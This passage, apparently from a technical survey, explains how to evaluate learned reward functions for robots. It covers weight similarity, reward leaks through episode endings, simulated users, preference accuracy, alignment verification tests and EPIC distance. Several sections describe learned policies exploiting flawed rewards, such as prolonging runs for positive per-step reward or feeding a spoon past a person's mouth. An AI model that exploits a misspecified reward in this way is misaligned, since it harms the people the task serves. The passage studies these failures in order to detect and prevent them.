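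These are worst cases, and knowing more about the weights can rule some of them out. In the cup example, both quantities are costs that can't be negative. If the learned w′ is smaller than the true w, then for every route

T + w′D ≤ T + wD ≤ (w/w′)(T + w′D).

The robot takes the route with the smallest T + w′D, so in any room the person's cost is at most w/w′ times the lowest possible if w′ is smaller than w, and at most w′/w times if w′ is larger. For the robot with w′ = 1.03, the bound is 1.94 times the minimum, and for the one with w′ = 5.2 it is 2.6 times. This ratio ranks the two robots in the opposite order to cosine similarity, and it gives a guarantee about behaviour, which cosine similarity does not. The argument assumes a true w, a complete list of features and costs that are never negative, so it should not be expected to carry over to a reward that a neural network learns from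 images.

To see how common the problem is, Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated three tasks: a vehicle following Dubins paths near people, a car driving beside another car, and a robot arm serving drinks. The arm chose between trajectories that Wilde and other colleagues had generated on a real robot for an earlier paper. For each task, they drew 100 random sets of weights, picked some of them as the true weights of users, and treated all 100 as estimates that a learning algorithm might have produced. Repeating this 40 times gave 1,000 combinations of user and environment. The table shows the mean correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how nearly two quantities lie on a straight line, and Spearman's measures how well their rankings agree.

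| | Dubins paths | Driving | Serving drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight similarity and relative reward, Pearson | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Weight similarity and relative reward, Spearman | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Training and test relative reward, Pearson | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Training and test relative reward, Spearman | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The Pearson correlation between weight similarity and reward varied widely across users and environments, from −0.39 to 0.96. For one user on Dubins paths, estimates with a similarity of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the reward on a normalised scale. In other environments, almost any estimate with a similarity above 0.5 did nearly as well as the true weights.

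This is because reward doesn't change smoothly with the weights. A robot avoiding an obstacle takes the same path for a range of weights, then switches to the other side. The cup robot switches at w = 1 and w = 5. Weight similarity doesn't account for where these switches occur, and they move when the room changes.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that neither class of measure is reliable. Their evidence is strong against weight similarity but more mixed against training reward, because the rankings in the driving task agreed fairly well between training and testing (0.76). In that task, training reward would often have correctly identified the better of two estimates. They also drew the estimates at random instead of learning them. Real algorithms should produce estimates closer to the truth, and the correlations might be different in that narrower range.

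They recommend several test environments, possibly the most difficult ones for the learned reward. In the cup example, one can choose rooms by the value of w at which the better route changes. This value is 5/3 in the second room and 3 in a third room with routes (T = 8, D = 4) and (T = 17, D = 1). A robot that takes the person's preferred route in both must have a w between 5/3 and 3, a much narrower range than the 1 to 5 that route B allows in the first room. Adding rooms at random would take longer to narrow the range this much, because many would have switching points outside the range still in doubt.

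### Episode endings that leak the reward

A true reward can leak to the learner through the rule that ends a run. The problem is best known in adversarial imitation learning, where a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the robot's, and the policy gets more reward for steps that look like the demonstrator's. If D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to a step being the demonstrator's, two common rewards are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Many implementations give zero reward after a run ends.

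*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that if every step earns a positive reward, the robot gains by prolonging the run, whatever the demonstrator did, and if every step earns a negative reward, it gains by ending the run. In the paper's example, the demonstrator goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, but a robot can return from state 2 to state 1 once before going to the goal. With γ = 0.99 and the rewards −log(1 − D) from a fully trained discriminator, this longer path earns about 37 per cent more than the demonstrated one.

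This can produce poor behaviour, but misleadingly good scores are a bigger problem for an evaluator. Many simulators stop a run when a walking robot falls over, so a robot that only tries to prolong its runs learns to stay upright. Suppose the cup simulator stopped whenever the robot bumped into the chair. A robot that earned +1 per second regardless of its behaviour would learn to avoid hitting it, and would appear to have learned this from the demonstrations.

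Freire and colleagues test for the bias with two environments that differ only in the true reward. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early. Each step earns +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Two implementations of the same algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), matched the expert when the reward was +1 and did worse than random when it was −1. Another implementation succeeded with −1 and failed with +1. A benchmark with only one of these environments would have led to the wrong conclusion about which implementation imitates better.

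Larger tasks show the same effect. In the five of Orsini and colleagues' ten tasks where longer runs went with better behaviour, the positive reward did much better than the alternatives. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that GAIL with positive rewards always ran to the time limit without learning the task. When a run could end in several ways, the robot finished sooner with negative rewards but succeeded less often than with rewards that could take either sign. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) observes that, in a simulated moon landing, ending the run after a crash is itself a useful signal. Without that rule, GAIL learned to land from some starting positions but hovered over the goal from others.

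Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the robot enters when the run ends and never leaves, and to learn a reward for it as for any other state. When Orsini and colleagues did this, the advantage of the positive reward disappeared. The other remedy is to make every run the same length. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the simulated arm tasks all last 500 steps and the walking tasks last 1,000. A fixed-length version of the cup task would always run for, say, 30 seconds, and the true reward would include a time penalty only until the delivery.

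An evaluator can also check for the leak directly by training one policy on a constant reward of +1 and another on −1, without demonstrations. If either scores nearly as well as the imitator, the imitator's high score is little evidence that it learned from the demonstrations.

### Synthetic demonstrators and simulated users

An agent trained on the true reward doesn't demonstrate as a person would. People pause to think, do the same thing in different ways and sometimes fail. Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. They had both human and synthetic demonstrations for two of their tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand.

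The best design depended on whether the demonstrations were synthetic or human. The reward log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, worked best with synthetic demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states usually improved results with synthetic data but worsened them with human data. Smaller discriminators and stronger measures against overfitting also worked better with human demonstrations. An evaluator who tested only with synthetic demonstrations could therefore recommend the wrong algorithm for a robot that people will teach.

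Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that two tasks are not many. In their human data, the demonstrators decided when they had finished, but the robot always had to continue for exactly 200 steps, so it could not match them perfectly. Fixed-length runs prevent one kind of leak, but they may have contributed to this difference. The true reward also didn't quite match the demonstrators' aim, because it was highest with the door fully open and people sometimes stopped just before that.

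Synthetic demonstrations also leave out some of the errors that matter most for preferences. In Merker and colleagues' account, human demonstrators may neglect the chair because they are concentrating on the cup, but an agent trained on w = 2 will not be distracted in this way. An evaluator who wants to know how an algorithm copes with such neglect has to build it into the synthetic demonstrator.

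When the robot learns from answers instead of demonstrations, a simulated user provides the answers, mainly because collecting them from people takes so long. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 preference rankings for one task on a real robot took about a day. Cao and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons in each training run for several of their tasks, which would take 25 days at that rate, although people can probably judge short simulated clips faster. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) notes that most robotics research on learning from preferences uses a reward function in place of people.

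The simplest simulated user compares the true returns of two runs and always picks the run with the higher one. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) simulated a user who moves a slider towards the better path, and moves it further when the difference in reward is larger. If the largest available difference moves the slider all the way, a cup user with w = 2 would push it fully towards B when shown A and B, and leave it in the middle when shown A and C. A more realistic version adds random noise to the slider's position, which they justify partly by saying that people may consider features the robot doesn't know about. But random noise averages out over many answers, while a neglected feature shifts the answers the same way every time, so this simulated user makes the problem look easier than it is.

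Even a few wrong answers from a simulated user can change the result. Cao and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the answers in the button task. The standard method succeeded in 16 per cent of runs when 10 per cent of the answers were wrong, and in 2 per cent when 15 per cent were wrong. Their own method starts from a rough reward written in advance and uses the answers only to correct it. With distances to the object and the goal as the rough reward, it succeeded in 99 and 46 per cent of runs respectively at the same two error rates. Even this more robust method lost about half its success, so a score obtained with an error-free simulated user is a poor prediction of results with people.

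### A true reward that people do not share

The procedure assumes that the true reward matches what people want. When Cao and colleagues replaced their simulated user with five volunteers, they found signs that this assumption can fail. The task was to open a window with a simulated robot arm. The volunteers watched pairs of short clips side by side and chose the better clip in each pair, for a total of 400 comparisons per training run. The interface showed each clip's return under the true reward to help with doubtful cases.

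Cao and colleagues illustrate one kind of pair in which most of the volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. They attribute this to movements that score well but still look clumsy or indirect. This is plausible because the true reward depends only on the distance from the hand to the handle and how far the window still has to move, so a jerky movement loses no reward as long as those distances are small.

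Cao and colleagues don't report on how many pairs the volunteers disagreed with the true reward, and five volunteers are very few. But the volunteers could see the returns on the screen, which should have made them more likely to agree with the true reward, so their disagreement is hard to dismiss as confusion about the task. Cao and colleagues then judged the trained robots by how often the robots opened the window. These scores show that the method can learn from human answers, but not whether the robots moved the way the volunteers had asked.

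Benchmark rewards contain other decisions that people might dispute. In one of the walking tasks, the true reward rises until the robot reaches 1 metre per second and then stays level, so going much faster doesn't reduce the robot's reward. When Cao and colleagues asked the language model GPT-5 to write a reward for the same task, its version penalised higher speeds. They count this as a departure from the task, which it is by the benchmark's definition, but someone who wants a robot to walk beside them might well prefer GPT-5's version.

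Scoring the same runs under several true rewards partly remedies this. For the cup, the evaluator needs only T and D from each run to calculate the regret for any w, without running the robot again. Route B has no regret for anyone whose w is between 1 and 5. Its regret is 1.5 for a person with w = 0.5, who would rather have the drink quickly, and 3 for a person with w = 8. Reporting all of these shows how far the result depends on the invented person. Using several rewards doesn't help if they all omit the same thing. A robot that lurches past the chair and one that glides past it have the same T and D, so they have the same regret for every w.

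## Testing the learned reward with held-out choices and test questions

The person in the chair probably can't say that their w is 2, but after watching two deliveries they can say which one they preferred. An evaluator can then check whether the learned reward ranks the two deliveries the same way, without anyone having to write down a true reward. This check takes little work because it doesn't require training a policy, but for the same reason it doesn't directly test what the robot will do.

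### Predicting choices

The evaluator shows people pairs of runs, asks which run in each pair they prefer, and holds some pairs out of training. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred run has the higher return under the learned reward. Hwang and colleagues used this score in their experiments with coloured cubes.

Accuracy ignores how close each decision was. Most learning algorithms turn the difference in return into a probability,

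P(run 1 over run 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂))),

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs under the learned reward. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probabilities given to the choices people actually made. Papers usually reverse its sign and call it a loss, so that lower is better. A model that gives every choice a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

Suppose the person prefers B to A and B to C, as someone with w = 2 would.

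| Learned w | P(B over A) | P(B over C) | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 50% | 0.44 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% | 0.05 |
| 4.9 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.32 |

The last three rewards all send the robot along B, but the loss is higher for w = 1.1 and w = 4.9, which are close to the values at which the robot would switch routes. Scaling a reward also changes its loss, even though the route stays the same. For example, multiplying the whole w = 1.1 reward by 20 reduces its loss to about 0.001, lower than that of the unscaled correct reward. An evaluator should therefore fit a scale for each reward on separate answers before comparing losses.

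Choices also leave out how much a person likes each run. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, point out that a choice between two runs carries a single bit and can't express that both were bad. Somebody who hates routes A and C equally gives the same answer as somebody who is happy with either. Kharyal and colleagues instead train rewards on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". An evaluator could hold out some of these ratings for testing, as with choices.

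### Agreement between rankings

When people have ranked several runs, one can measure how well the whole ranking agrees with the learned reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient for this. It applies a standard measure of rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, to the pairs that the person has compared:

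σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

Here P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, Q is the number they put in opposite orders, X₀ is the number tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

The items in the ranking can be gambles as well as single runs. In the paper's example, a reward gives a car a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Comparing only the three certain outcomes would have given a perfect score and failed to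 show that the reward penalises crashes too little.

For the cup, the person ranks B first, with A and C tied. A learned w of 0.9 gets one pair right and one wrong, so σ = 0. A learned w of 4.9 gets both right but breaks the tie between A and C, so σ = 2/√(2 × 3) ≈ 0.82. A learned w of 1.9 is much nearer the true value, but it gets the same score because it also breaks the tie. Learned rewards rarely give two runs exactly equal returns, so every tie in the person's ranking lowers the best score one can realistically expect.

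Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if, and only if, the runs in each compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Over an endless run these terms cancel, except for the first:

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

Shaping lowers the returns of two runs that start in the same place by the same amount, so their order stays the same. If one starts by the kettle and the other by the door, some choice of Φ will reverse their order. The proof covers runs of infinite length, but the return of a clip that stops after n steps also keeps a term γⁿΦ(sₙ), so shaping can reverse the order of two clips that start in the same place and end in different places. Complete deliveries from a single starting point are therefore safer test material than short clips.

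Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people who design rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent that has to find food and water on a four-by-four grid. When they saw only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 runs, they picked the function that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. When they also saw each function's coefficient, this rose to 93 per cent, and their average rating of the workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale.

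However, the study used a formula in place of a human expert. The researchers ranked the 12 runs by how long the agent went without hunger, and they used the same measure to decide which reward had trained better agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient conveys the information in a ranking more clearly than a table of rewards does, but not that rankings by real people contain the right information. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to rank the runs. In this small grid, coefficients from 12 runs correlated strongly with those from 1,200, but a robot that can move in more ways may require ranking more runs.

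*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the coefficient to guide people who adjust rewards by hand, and a variant, Soft-TAC, to learn rewards automatically. Once someone has tuned a reward to raise its coefficient, the ranking they used is no longer independent evidence, so the evaluator needs new comparisons.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A learned reward can predict nearly every held-out choice and still train a robot to behave very badly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this in three simulations, in which a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. A program supplied 52,326 preferences based on a known true reward, far more than most projects could collect from people. Tien and colleagues then trained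 one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The first figure in each pair in the table is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Success rate | 10% / 83% | 60% / 99% | 1% / 97% |
| Return under the true reward | −42.7 / −5.6 | −27.4 / 128.9 | −47.2 / 248.4 |
| Return under the learned reward | 45.0 / 3.4 | 277.2 / 124.0 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

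Poor training can't be the explanation, because the learned reward scored the bad policy higher than the good one in all three tasks (bottom row).

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward rose as the signed distance between spoon and mouth fell, and this distance keeps falling if the spoon goes past the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The held-out pairs came from the same kind of runs as the training pairs, so almost none showed a spoon behind a head.

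The same can happen with the cup. Suppose the learned reward has the correct w but counts a second as close only if the robot is in front of the chair. Another route, X, goes behind the chair and takes seven seconds, all close to the person. Under the person's preferences, X has a penalty of 7 + 2 × 7 = 21, but under the learned reward its penalty is only 7, less than B's 11. The robot takes X every time, with a regret of 10.

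Suppose the evaluator has 1,000 held-out pairs, of which 20 include X and the rest compare B with A or C. The learned reward is wrong about the 20 and right about the rest, so its accuracy is 98 per cent. If only two pairs included X, its accuracy would be 99.8 per cent, and the robot would still take X every time. The regret can be the full 10 at any accuracy below 100 per cent if X is rare enough in the test.

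If the test covers every pair of routes the robot could take, a low number of errors limits how bad its choice can be. A learned reward that ranks a route first when r other routes are better must be wrong on at least r pairs. An evaluator who tested every pair and found three errors would therefore know that the robot's choice was at worst the fourth best. But a given error rate guarantees much less as the number of routes grows. Ten either-or decisions produce 1,024 routes and 523,776 pairs. A reward that put the worst route first but ranked all the others correctly would be wrong on 1,023 pairs, making it 99.8 per cent accurate.

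A common precaution is to penalise the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. Let p(x) be the share of recorded runs that take route x, G(x) the return of that route under the learned reward, and β the strength of the penalty. With the usual penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded behaviour), the best policy takes route x with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(G(x)/β). Suppose the demonstrator took B in 97 per cent of runs and each of A, C and X in 1 per cent.

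| Strength of penalty β | Share of runs on X | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 9.7 |
| 1 | 36% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.7 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 0.19 |
| Copy the demonstrator | 1% | 0.16 |

The penalty limits the damage, but every setting is worse than copying the demonstrator. A very strong penalty is safe only because the learned reward then has almost no effect on the policy, which would copy a demonstrator who always took A just as closely. Held-out accuracy can't help to choose β, because it measures the reward and doesn't change with the penalty.

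It does help to ask about the robot's own behaviour. After training a policy on the learned reward, the evaluator can pair its runs with demonstrations and ask people which they prefer. In the cup example, a single comparison of X with B reveals the error. Tien and colleagues likewise stress data coverage and asking for more feedback as learning proceeds. The evaluator should score comparisons involving the robot's runs separately, because averaging them with thousands of easy pairs would hide their results again.

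### What people judge when they choose

So far, we have assumed that people choose the run with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this assumption is often wrong when people compare short clips.

Suppose that one three-second clip shows the robot setting off along route B, still far from the chair, and another shows it driving away from the person for three seconds. Each clip has a summed reward of −3, so the usual model expects people to be indifferent. Most people would surely prefer the first, because the second robot now has further to go. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how much return a clip gives up compared with acting optimally. If chance plays no part in the movements, this quantity, the regret of the clip, is

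regret(clip) = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the best return still obtainable from state s. For the first clip it is −11 − (−3 − 8) = 0. For the second it is −11 − (−3 − 14) = 6, since the robot has wasted three seconds and needs three more to get back. The regret model puts the difference between the two regrets into the same formula that the usual model applies to sums, and predicts that people choose the first clip 99.8 per cent of the time.

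To see which model fits better, Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The participants first learned a game in which a van crosses a grid of roads, earning $50 for reaching its destination and losing $50 for hitting a sheep and a small amount for each move. They then compared pairs of short clips. Because the researchers knew the reward they had taught, they could compute both the summed reward and the regret of every clip.

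| Model of choice | Loss on held-out preferences |
|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model fits better, but neither model fits well. The regret model's loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the other model's loss of 0.62. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because participants could also call two clips the same, and each such answer gives either model a loss of at least 0.69. The researchers had also discarded data from people who seemed not to understand the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, and less careful participants would presumably be harder to predict.

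With large training sets, rewards learned under either the regret model or the summed-reward model led to near-optimal driving, but with smaller sets the regret model did so more often. Even so, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the summed-reward model remains appealing because it is simpler to use and much existing research builds on it.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, work out what happens when an algorithm assumes people choose by summed reward but they actually choose by regret. The algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for any other action by the amount of return it gives up. This mistake need not be harmful, because an exact optimal advantage, used as a reward, has the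 same best policies as the true reward. It is also easy to learn from, because the robot can tell immediately which action is best. Approximation errors can do more harm, for instance by giving a loop of movements a positive total reward that the robot can collect repeatedly.

An evaluator should still worry about this when the robot moves to another room, because how much worse an action is than the best option depends on which options are available. In the first room, choosing A or C at the start is 3 worse than choosing B. Suppose the learned function subtracts 3 for each of those choices. In the earlier case of the suitcase and the moved chair, B is blocked and C is 2 better for the person than A, but the learned function still subtracts 3 for either. It therefore gives the robot no reason to choose C over A, even though its predictions in the first room could have been perfect.

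Under the summed model, comparing clips of equal length also cannot detect a constant added to the reward for every second, because the constant raises both sums equally and changes no predicted choice. It matters for deliveries because they differ in length. Adding 3 per second to the cup reward changes the returns of A, B and C to 4, 16 and 28, so the robot gains by prolonging the run, as it did with the positive rewards in adversarial imitation learning. Knox and colleagues had this problem in their own experiments, where rewards learned under the summed model did catastrophically badly without a correction.

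Complete runs avoid most of these difficulties. When two runs start in the same state, end with the task finished and involve no chance, the two models give identical predictions. Comparing runs of different lengths also reveals a constant added to the reward, because the altered reward wrongly predicts that people prefer C to B. If people can only watch clips, the evaluator can at least calculate the loss under both models and check whether the ranking of the learned rewards depends on which model is used.

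### Questions a robot can pass or fail

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a robot is good enough. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare this to a driving test, in which a few well-chosen questions should separate the robots that behave as a person wants from those that don't. They call a policy π ε-value aligned in an environment if

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s,

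where both values use the person's reward and V^π(s) is the return that the policy earns from s. With ε = 0, the policy must be optimal. The condition covers every state, so a robot that delivers the cup perfectly but behaves badly after someone nudges it off course fails. The aim is to find the shortest test that keeps two error rates within set limits: the rate at which misaligned robots pass and the rate at which aligned robots fail.

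The evaluator can put several kinds of question to the robot:

| Question | What the robot supplies | Can it establish exact alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Its weights, or its reward in chosen states | Yes, given the assumptions below |
| Value | The return it expects from chosen states and actions | Yes, given the assumptions below |
| Preference | Which of two runs it ranks higher | Yes, given the assumptions below |
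| Action | What it does in a chosen state | No |

Brown and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the person and the robot share. They also assume that the robot is rational, meaning it only takes actions that are optimal under its own reward. Rationality lets an evaluator infer behaviour from answers. Without it, a finite number of action questions can't prove exact alignment, since a robot that acts at random might happen to choose well every time.

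In the cup example, preference questions are enough. The person prefers B to both alternatives, and a robot with weight w agrees if

- B beats A: 9 + w < 6 + 4w, so w > 1;
- B beats C: 9 + w < 14, so w < 5.

Any rational robot that gives both answers takes route B, so the evaluator can certify it for the first room with two questions, without finding its exact w. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere fails, because it ranks the routes as equal and the test requires a strict preference.

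In the second room from the earlier comparison of learned weights, a robot agrees with the person only if its w is above 5/3. A robot with w = 1.1 would pass the first two questions but choose the wrong route in this room, so the evaluator needs a third question that asks the robot to rank the room's two routes. This makes the first question redundant, because any w above 5/3 is also above 1, and the evaluator can verify agreement in both rooms with the other two. When there are many features, Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove questions that others make redundant.

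The questions should compare the best behaviour with something worse. Asking the robot to rank A against C would be a poor test, because the person is indifferent between them and a robot can rank either one higher and still always take B. When ε is above zero, Brown and colleagues also drop questions for which the estimated difference in value is less than ε. Setting ε = 4 would remove both questions about the first room, which is right because the worst of the three routes has a regret of only 3.

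In small grid worlds where the person's reward was known, tests that used reward weights or preferences made no errors. Tests that used only the robot's actions were less reliable. One method queried the robot's action in states where the best action was much better than the average action. It needed many questions, which were often redundant, and its accuracy depended on a threshold that the evaluator had to tune. Another queried actions along informative trajectories and was nearly perfect, though it occasionally passed a misaligned robot. Action-only tests are still useful for a cloned policy, which has no reward to query.

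In a driving simulator, Brown and colleagues also built tests from people's answers rather than from a written reward. With a simulated user, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one of them used only six of the 100 questions the user had answered. More than 50 answers brought only small gains. In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72 per cent on a set of rewards chosen so that about half were aligned.

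It is hard to tell how much of the remaining 28 per cent was due to the test. The researchers had no true reward for their own preferences, so they called a learned reward aligned if its best trajectory looked reasonable. They describe this procedure as unjustified because it doesn't examine unusual states. Wrong answers from people also matter more in a pass-or-fail test than in an average. If a person answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, all six answers in a six-question test will be correct only 74 per cent of the time, and a single error can make every aligned robot fail. Asking each question more than once, or asking several people, reduces this risk.

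A test for one room doesn't certify the robot in other rooms unless the evaluator adds questions, as with the second room. Brown and colleagues prove that, in principle, two specially built environments are enough to certify a rational robot in every environment with the same states and the same true reward. The evaluator first scales the person's reward to run from 0 to 1. In nearly every state, the robot can either stay put or take a gamble that leads to the person's best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst. An aligned robot stays in the first environment, where α is slightly below the scaled reward of the current state, and gambles in the second, where α is slightly above it. A robot that does both in every state must value each state almost as the person does. However, the evaluator has to know the person's reward, control what every action does, and see the robot's choice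 in every state, which is hardly possible outside a small simulation.

The assumption of rationality is the easiest to check on a real robot, and it often fails. The badly trained robot from earlier, which has learned w = 2 but takes route A, would answer all three cup questions correctly. The evaluator should therefore also run the robot in both rooms and see whether it takes the routes its answers imply.

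## Comparing two reward functions directly

Test questions check a learned reward only on the choices they contain. An evaluator who also has the true reward, as in a simulator, can compare the two functions on every kind of step the robot might take. This comparison doesn't require training a policy and can reveal an error that would affect the robot only in another room. Simply subtracting one reward from the other is misleading, because reward functions with very different values can lead to the same behaviour.

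### Different numbers, same behaviour

Scale is the simplest reason that the distance between two reward functions can fail to show whether they rank policies the same way. *STARC* points out that multiplying a reward by a large positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Conversely, a reward can be scaled down until it nearly equals its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

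Potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, is harder to recognise. Engineers choose the function Φ, called a potential, to speed up training, for example by rewarding a robot as it gets nearer to its goal. Over a run of n steps, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each step adds a term for the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains over an endless run with γ below 1. The robot doesn't choose where it starts, so this term changes every policy's return by the same amount and the best policies stay the same.

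Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this and also showed that any other change to a reward, apart from rescaling, may produce worse policies unless one knows more about the environment. Klassen's (2016) slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and went round in circles because its bonus did not come from a potential. The cup robot could do something similar if it earned 3 for each metre it moved towards its destination and lost nothing for moving away. Each time it rolled one metre forward and one metre back, it would earn 3 and lose 2 for the two seconds, so it could keep gaining reward without ever arriving. A bonus derived from a potential would subtract 3 on the return trip.

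An example with two states, x and y, shows how shaping affects the difference between two reward functions. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the true reward is 1 for any step that ends in y. The table shows this reward, a version shaped with a potential of 0 at x and 4 at y, and a different reward for staying in the same state.

| | x to x | x to y | y to x | y to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
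| Shaping term | 0 | 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| Reward for staying put | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On average, the shaped reward differs from the true reward by 2 and the reward for staying put differs by only 0.5, so the reward for staying put is closer by this measure. But a robot with the shaped reward goes to y and stays there, as it should, while a robot with the reward for staying put never leaves x if it starts there.

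### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance that ignores both scale and shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two stages. The first, canonicalisation, rewrites each reward in a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

The small letters stand for one particular transition, from state s through action a to state s′. The capitals stand for a random action and two independent random states, and E takes the average over them. The formula is easier to read if m(s) stands for the average reward for leaving s by a random action to a random state, and m̄ for the average of m over all states:

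C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − m(s) + γm(s′) − γm̄.

Each term has a purpose:

- Subtracting m(s) removes the potential of the starting state. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers the reward for every step out of s by 1, so R(s, a, s′) and m(s) fall together and their difference stays the same.
- Adding γm(s′) removes the potential of the state the robot reaches. Raising Φ(s′) by 1 raises R(s, a, s′) by γ but lowers m(s′) by 1, and the two effects cancel.
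- Subtracting γm̄ removes what remains of any constant.

The two middle terms are a potential shaping with m as the potential, so the canonical reward has the same best policies as the original.

In the two-state world, with both states equally likely, the shaped reward has m(x) = (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, m(y) = (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5 and m̄ = −0.5. The canonical value for the step from x to y is therefore

3 − 1.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) − 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.5.

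Doing the same for the other steps gives (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5). For the true reward, m is 0.5 in both states, and the canonical form is again (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

The second stage measures how closely the two canonical rewards vary together. It uses the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. The distance is 0 when one reward is a positively scaled copy of the other, 0.707 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are exact opposites. Adding a constant to either reward makes no difference.

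| Compared with the true reward | Pearson distance before canonicalisation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 0.447 | 0 |
| Reward for staying put | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The Pearson distance alone removes the effect of scale but not of shaping, so the first row needs both stages. The canonical form of the reward for staying put is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which is uncorrelated with the canonical form of the true reward. If the evaluator had only watched robots that started in y, the robot would have stayed there under either reward, and the two rewards would have looked equally good.

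Gleave and colleagues give a similar example on a grid of nine cells. Two rewards, Path and Cliff, lead to the same best route if the robot always moves in the chosen direction. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid a possible penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, but the rollout method might find no difference if the robot never slips during the test.

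### The distance between two values of w

The cup reward depends only on the robot's condition in each second: 0 after the delivery, −1 while it is under way and clear of the person, and −1 − w while it is close. For a reward r(s) that depends only on the current state, m(s) is simply r(s), so the formula reduces to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = γ(r(s′) − r̄),

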